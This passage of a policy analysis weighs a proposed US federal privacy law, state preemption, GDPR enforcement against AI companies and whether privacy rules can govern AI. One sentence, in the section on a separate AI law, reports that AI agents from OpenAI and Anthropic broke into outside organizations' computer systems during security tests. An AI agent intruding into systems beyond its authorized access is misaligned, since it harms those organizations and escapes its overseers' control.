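EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology also object to the standard itself. Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC told the June hearing that companies could go on using data "however they please" as long as they disclosed it in a privacy policy. In *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, Null (2026) called the bill "a major step back" from the earlier ones. But here they are objecting to a weak law, and a single national standard could be strict.

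In the dispute over lawsuits, Null argues that people need to be able to sue because the FTC and state attorneys general have too little money to pursue every violation. Republicans worry that lawyers would bring too many cases. According to Null, the 2022 and 2024 bills settled on a right to sue that focused more on court orders to stop a practice than on damages.

Nearly everyone covered by a comprehensive state law already lacks that right, so dropping it takes little from them. People in Illinois have more to lose because their biometric law lets individuals sue. Hendrix pointed to fairly large settlements and judgments against companies under that law and a similar one in Texas.

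### A bargain, or a smaller first step

In 2020, Kerry and his Brookings colleagues proposed that Congress override much of the states' comprehensive privacy law and, in return, give Americans strong protections and some right to redress when a privacy violation caused substantial injury. Kerry sees little chance that any comprehensive bill can pass without such a bargain. The 2022 bill and the original 2024 bill both followed this model.

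He criticizes the 2026 bill as close to the lowest common denominator of state laws. He thinks its broad preemption makes a bargain harder and that the two sides are further apart than in 2020. More states now have laws to defend. Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, was once willing to support a preemptive federal law if it protected people at least as well as Colorado's did, a condition H.R. 8413 would not meet.

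In April Kerry suggested that a change of control in Congress might push Republicans to settle before January, while the prospect of two more years of vetoes might persuade Democrats to negotiate. The change of control has now happened. He also noted that similar incentives had failed to produce a law in earlier election years.

In August 2026 two other Brookings researchers, Tanner and Turner Lee, proposed that Congress start with children's privacy. This has practical appeal, since West said in February that Congress had come close to passing a children's safety law. But a children's privacy law would do nothing for the adult in Ohio, and it would add another law for one group of people to a system that West wants to make less piecemeal. It would also face the preemption fight, because many states have their own laws to protect children online.

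### Where West stands

West addressed the role of the states in February 2026, while discussing the executive order on state AI laws that President Trump had signed in December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money, and asked officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI rules. The order itself could not cancel a state law, since that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling.

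West thought the order was narrower than many people realized, because it exempted subjects such as data center permits and some state laws on social media. He slightly overstated how narrow it was. The exemptions, which include child safety and data center infrastructure, limit the law that officials were to propose to Congress but do not protect states from the lawsuits.

West's main objection to a moratorium on state AI regulation was that after three or five years, the tools would be part of everything people do online and "almost impossible to regulate." This is a good argument against a moratorium, which stops the states from regulating without replacing their rules. It is weaker against a federal law that immediately replaces state rules with strong ones.

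In the same conversation, according to Brookings' transcript, he said that when California passes privacy or AI laws, they become almost "a defacto national standard," because companies don't want to make different products for different states. He gave no examples, but in November 2019 Microsoft announced that it would extend the main rights in California's privacy law to customers across the United States.

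One company's promise is weak evidence of a national standard. West's explanation fits a product that is expensive to make in two versions, such as a car. A deletion right is different because a company can ask where a customer lives and refuse a request from someone in Ohio. California's one-step deletion service, for example, is for Californians.

If West were right about California, a national privacy law would also matter less, because people in Ohio would already have most of California's protections. Supporters of a single standard could use his remark too, by asking why California's voters should set the rules for everyone else.

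West's three positions fit together most easily if federal law sets a minimum standard that states can exceed. Congress would protect people in states without a privacy law, California could continue to go further, and states could keep regulating AI. The positions are also compatible with Kerry's bargain, because West's warning was about AI laws and he did not say that state privacy laws must remain in force. He said states had adopted stronger privacy protections "in the absence of a national privacy bill," which could mean that he sees them as a substitute for one.

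The SECURE Data Act is much harder to reconcile with what West said. It would displace most of the California privacy law whose influence he described. It could also override state AI laws, because it regulates automated decisions and would preempt any state law that relates to its provisions. States that require companies to explain or review such decisions might lose those rules, and the bill would give people only a right to opt out of decisions made without human involvement.

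## How much of AI a privacy law can govern

West says a national privacy law would help govern AI but would not be enough. Some other supporters of such a law want AI regulation to start with it. To justify that, they have to show that rules on personal data cover much of what AI does.

### The case for starting with privacy

Kerry (2023), in *How privacy legislation can help address AI*, built his case on the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, which would also have made companies examine their algorithms. A company with at least $250 million in annual revenue and data from five million people or devices would have had to assess its riskier algorithms every year, covering their design, training data and outputs. Other companies would have filed a simpler evaluation with the FTC. Kerry wanted the bill to also make companies measure results before and after release and tell the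 public when they use personal data in decisions about people.

West conceded that privacy law could not solve every problem with AI. His reason for starting there was mostly practical, since Congress had a privacy bill that followed years of hearings and was only beginning to work on AI. That reason is weaker now that the bill has died.

Amba Kak, who co-directs the AI Now Institute and has advised the FTC on AI, testified to a Senate committee in July 2024. Her argument in *The Need to Protect Americans’ Privacy and the AI Accelerant*, which doesn't depend on any one bill, was that writing AI rules from scratch suits the largest companies because it causes delay and gives them time to shape the result. She wanted Congress to strengthen the tools regulators already have, starting with limits on data, and then look for gaps.

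Kak comes closest to supplying the premise West leaves out, that a privacy law should come before other AI rules. But privacy law has moved no faster in Congress. If lawmakers had decided in 2022 to hold back AI rules until a privacy law passed, those rules would still be on hold.

### What would change for developers and users of AI

Data minimization applies when data is collected. Suppose the weather app on the Ohio woman's phone records her location every five minutes, or 288 times a day. A forecast requires only her town, a few times a day. Under a strict rule, the app's developer could collect no more than that, so nobody could later train a model on records of her mornings at the dialysis center. The rule would apply even if she had tapped "agree," which Kak considers its most important feature. The weaker rule in most state laws would allow both the tracking and the training if the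 privacy notice mentioned them.

Purpose limits restrict how a company uses data it already holds. A company that stores people's emails to deliver them might not be allowed to train a chatbot on them. Kak's example is Amazon, which kept recordings of children's voices and argued that they would help improve its Alexa assistant. The FTC rejected that argument and penalized the company under COPPA, which limits how long companies may keep young children's data. No general federal law sets such a limit for adults' data.

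Kak probably expects too much of these rules in one case. She suggested that Microsoft might never have announced Recall, a feature that continuously takes screenshots of a person's computer, if the law had required it to assess the risks first. But Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024, six years after it became subject to the GDPR, which requires such an assessment for high-risk uses of personal data.

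Both limits also give less protection to material that people have posted publicly. Most state privacy laws exempt publicly available information, and developers have copied huge amounts of it from the web.

A third change concerns inference. Calo (2024), a law professor at the University of Washington, testified at the same hearing that AI can "derive the intimate from the available." By 2012 the retailer Target could tell from changes in customers' shopping which of them were pregnant. Researchers later used parents' Twitter activity to identify postpartum depression with 83% accuracy. Many privacy laws protect only sensitive data, so a company can get around them by inferring sensitive facts from ordinary data. Calo proposed that companies should have the same duties when they infer such facts as when they collect them. The broker that labeled the Ohio woman as a kidney patient would then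 need the same permission to infer her condition as to obtain her medical file.

Rules on automated decisions apply last, when someone uses a model's output to judge a person. They are easy to avoid if any human involvement exempts a decision. The EU's highest court made them harder to avoid in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. It ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. The bureau therefore has duties too, even when a bank employee signs the rejection letter.

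### Expertise and individual control

Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thinks privacy law already covers too much. He wrote in *Privacy Law Is Devouring Internet Law (and Other Doctrines)…To Everyone’s Detriment* (2023) that privacy experts who set policy outside their field will make avoidable mistakes and give privacy too much weight against other interests. His example was a California law on the design of online services for children. He said it left questions about children's well-being to the state's privacy agency, which had "zero expertise" in the subject.

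The privacy scholar Daniel Solove treated Goldman as representative of those who doubt that privacy law suits AI, although Goldman was not writing about AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Privacy*, Solove (2024) replied that most of AI's privacy problems are variations on old ones, such as collection without consent, surveillance and unfair decisions. He agreed that existing law falls far short, but argued that a well-designed privacy law "would go a long way toward addressing" these problems.

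Solove's reply works for problems that privacy regulators have handled for decades, but it gives no reason to think they could judge whether a model would help someone build a weapon. Goldman wants privacy experts "at the table" as long as they don't overrule everyone else. Calo's testimony suggests a way to meet much of the objection. He asked Congress to revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on new technologies for about twenty years, and to fund the government's technical standards institute properly. A new AI agency would need the same kind of staff.

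Most privacy laws descend from the Fair Information Practices, principles that Americans drew up in the early 1970s for organizations that keep records on people. The principles let a person find out what is in their file, correct it and object to its use for other purposes. In *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, a Stanford white paper, King and Meinhardt (2024) argue that mass data collection for AI also harms society as a whole, and that people cannot fix this by exercising these rights individually.

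Refusing to share personal data protects a person's record, but it doesn't prevent a company from making predictions about her. If one shopper in a hundred refuses to let a store use her data, the store can still train a model on data from the other ninety-nine. Once she buys something, the model can guess as much about her as about them.

But King and Meinhardt's remedies are largely changes to privacy law. They want companies to collect data only from people who opt in, regulators to track where training data comes from, and new intermediaries to exercise people's rights for them. California's one-step deletion service is a modest example of the last idea. Their criticism therefore applies most strongly to the notice-and-choice laws of most American states and to the SECURE Data Act, which follows the same model. It applies less to a strict limit on collection, because nobody has to make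 a request.

### What the GDPR has done to AI

Europe has had a strict privacy law throughout the era of AI chatbots. In the best-known case, a fault in ChatGPT in March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored access about four weeks later, after adding an age check, giving users more information, and letting them object to the use of their data for training.

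The authority's later fine achieved less. In November 2024, the authority decided to fine OpenAI €15 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the authority found that the company had trained ChatGPT on users' data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with them. A court in Rome suspended the decision in March 2025 and annulled it on March 18, 2026.

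The court based its ruling on jurisdiction, as its full reasoning showed when it appeared in May. Early coverage had taken the ruling as a rejection of the authority's findings. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company answers mainly to the regulator of the EU country where it has its main European base. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in 2024, after the investigation began, and the court held that Italy then lost the right to decide the case. As PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) points out, the court did not find OpenAI innocent. Three years after the first order, no court had decided whether the original training was lawful.

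In other cases too, regulators have changed a company's behavior more readily than they have collected fines. In June 2024 Meta paused a plan to train AI on Europeans' public posts after Ireland's regulator asked it to. Meta began the training nearly a year later, after notifying users and offering them a way to object. Kak noted that Meta had given American users no such notice. By contrast, several European authorities have fined Clearview AI, an American company that built a facial recognition database from photos on the web. The Dutch authority alone imposed a fine of €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview has no office in the EU and denies that the GDPR applies to it.

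The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out a common position on AI models in December 2024. Under this position, a developer can call a trained model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or by accident, is insignificant. A developer may also rely on its "legitimate interests" instead of asking everyone for consent, provided that it needs the data for its purpose and people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Regulators have to check this case by case.

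Under the European Data Protection Board's position, regulators can order a developer that trained a model unlawfully to delete the dataset or even the model. But if the developer then makes the model truly anonymous, the GDPR no longer covers how anyone uses it, though the developer could still face a penalty for the training.

### What the GDPR has cost

Europe's privacy rules also have measurable drawbacks. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to leave and that new arrivals fell by half. From a model of the market, they estimated that consumers' benefit from apps would fall by about a third in the long run.

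In *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (2024), Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and Peng used seven years of records from a large cloud computing provider to compare European firms with similar American ones. After the GDPR, the European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less processing than the American firms. They calculated that the regulation had the same effect as a 20% rise in the cost of data.

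These results support West and Allen's 2018 warning that the GDPR would burden European companies. They don't show whether the burden was worth it, because neither study puts a value on the privacy people gained. The 26% drop in storage is partly what data minimization is meant to achieve. Both studies rely largely on data from before ChatGPT, so they can't show how much the GDPR has held back current AI. Solove doubts that loosening the law would help much, and on his TeachPrivacy blog he called it "magical thinking" to hope that cuts to the GDPR will produce European AI.

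In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the GDPR and other digital laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports that the Commission promised savings of €5 billion by 2029. The most important proposal for AI is a new article on using personal data to develop and run AI systems on the basis of legitimate interest. The Commission also wanted to allow some use of sensitive data in AI and to narrow the definition of personal data.

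The member states opposed the AI article in April 2026, according to Agence Europe (2026), although the EU's own data protection bodies had said they could accept it with safeguards. But on October 21 the states agreed on a negotiating position that includes a version of the article. They kept the existing definition of personal data, White reported in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The first draft of their position had also dropped the Commission's changes to the article on automated decisions. EDRi welcomed this omission on behalf of digital rights groups in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

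Sources disagree on how much the new article would change. noyb (2026), in *AI: EU Member States approve “digital expropriation”*, says that companies could use almost any personal data "in the context of AI" because the law would presume that their interest prevails. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, notes that people would keep a right to object. noyb answers that people already have this right, so the text adds no real safeguard. noyb has a point, because the board's 2024 opinion requires a developer to show that its interest outweighs people's rights, and a presumption would relieve it of much of that work.

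None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the two sides must then negotiate. If Congress copied the current GDPR, it might adopt a standard for AI that Europe was about to relax.

### A separate law for AI

The EU did not treat the GDPR as sufficient for AI, and in 2024 it adopted the AI Act, which sets requirements according to risk. The act bans a few uses, requires developers to test and document high-risk systems, and places duties on the makers of the most capable general models. Many of these rules apply whether or not a system uses personal data. For example, a machine that sorts parts in a factory can injure a worker without using any personal data. In June 2026 the Parliament approved changes to simplify the act but kept its main provisions, according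 to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

A privacy law does least to govern the harm an AI system causes by its own actions. In 2026, for example, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organizations' computer systems during security tests, and the harm did not depend on anyone misusing personal data.

### California's rules on automated decisions

California has tried to regulate some AI through its privacy law. The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote rules on automated decisions that took effect in January 2026, and businesses already using such technology must comply by January 2027. The rules cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgment in decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or health care. A business must tell people before it uses the software, explain on request how it reached a result, and in many cases let them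 opt out. It can sometimes offer an appeal to a human instead of an opt-out.

The agency defined human involvement more strictly than the SECURE Data Act would. Under the agency's definition, the reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, examine it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

The rules also cover employees, so they partly address West's example of keystroke monitoring. An employer that systematically monitors its staff and uses software to infer how well they work must first assess the risks to their privacy, though it may still monitor them. Uber drivers in Europe have gone further under the GDPR, using their right to see their data to defend their rights at work. In a study described by Turki (2026) in *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO*, a European trade union institute expects the Digital Omnibus to weaken such rights.

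Goldman's worry about privacy agencies had some influence in California. Earlier drafts of the state privacy agency's rules covered AI more broadly and would have let people opt out of profiling for some advertising. Business groups and some legislators argued that the agency was exceeding its powers, and Governor Gavin Newsom urged it to narrow the rules. The agency removed the broader AI coverage and the advertising opt-out. The remaining rules are close to the traditional subject of privacy law, which is the use of a person's data to make a decision about that person.

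### Whether privacy law makes people trust AI

Calo, like West, argues that weak privacy protection undermines trust in technology. He cites a 2023 Pew survey in which 81% of Americans expected AI companies to use their information in ways that would make them uncomfortable. That figure is more relevant than West's figure on general concern because it is about personal data, but it doesn't show that a law would reassure anyone.

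*How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, does not show the greater trust in AI in the EU than in the United States that one might expect if a privacy law increased trust. Half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and so were half of Italians, whose regulator had done more than any other to enforce the GDPR against chatbots. In the United States, 44% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI well, compared with 22% in Greece.

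Gillespie and colleagues' *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025), a broader study, supports the same conclusion. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and found that 57% of those in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, compared with 39% in advanced economies, where privacy laws are often stricter.

These surveys don't show that privacy laws reduce trust, either. Countries also differ in income, AI use, press coverage of AI and trust in government. The GDPR applies throughout the EU, so it cannot explain why Greeks and Germans answer differently. Europeans may also be reacting to the AI Act.

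A fairer test would follow people on both sides of a state border before and after one state's privacy law took effect. Kentucky's law took effect in January 2026, while neighboring Ohio still has none. Researchers would also have to ask whether people in Kentucky knew about the law, since a law they have never heard of can affect their trust only through what companies do.
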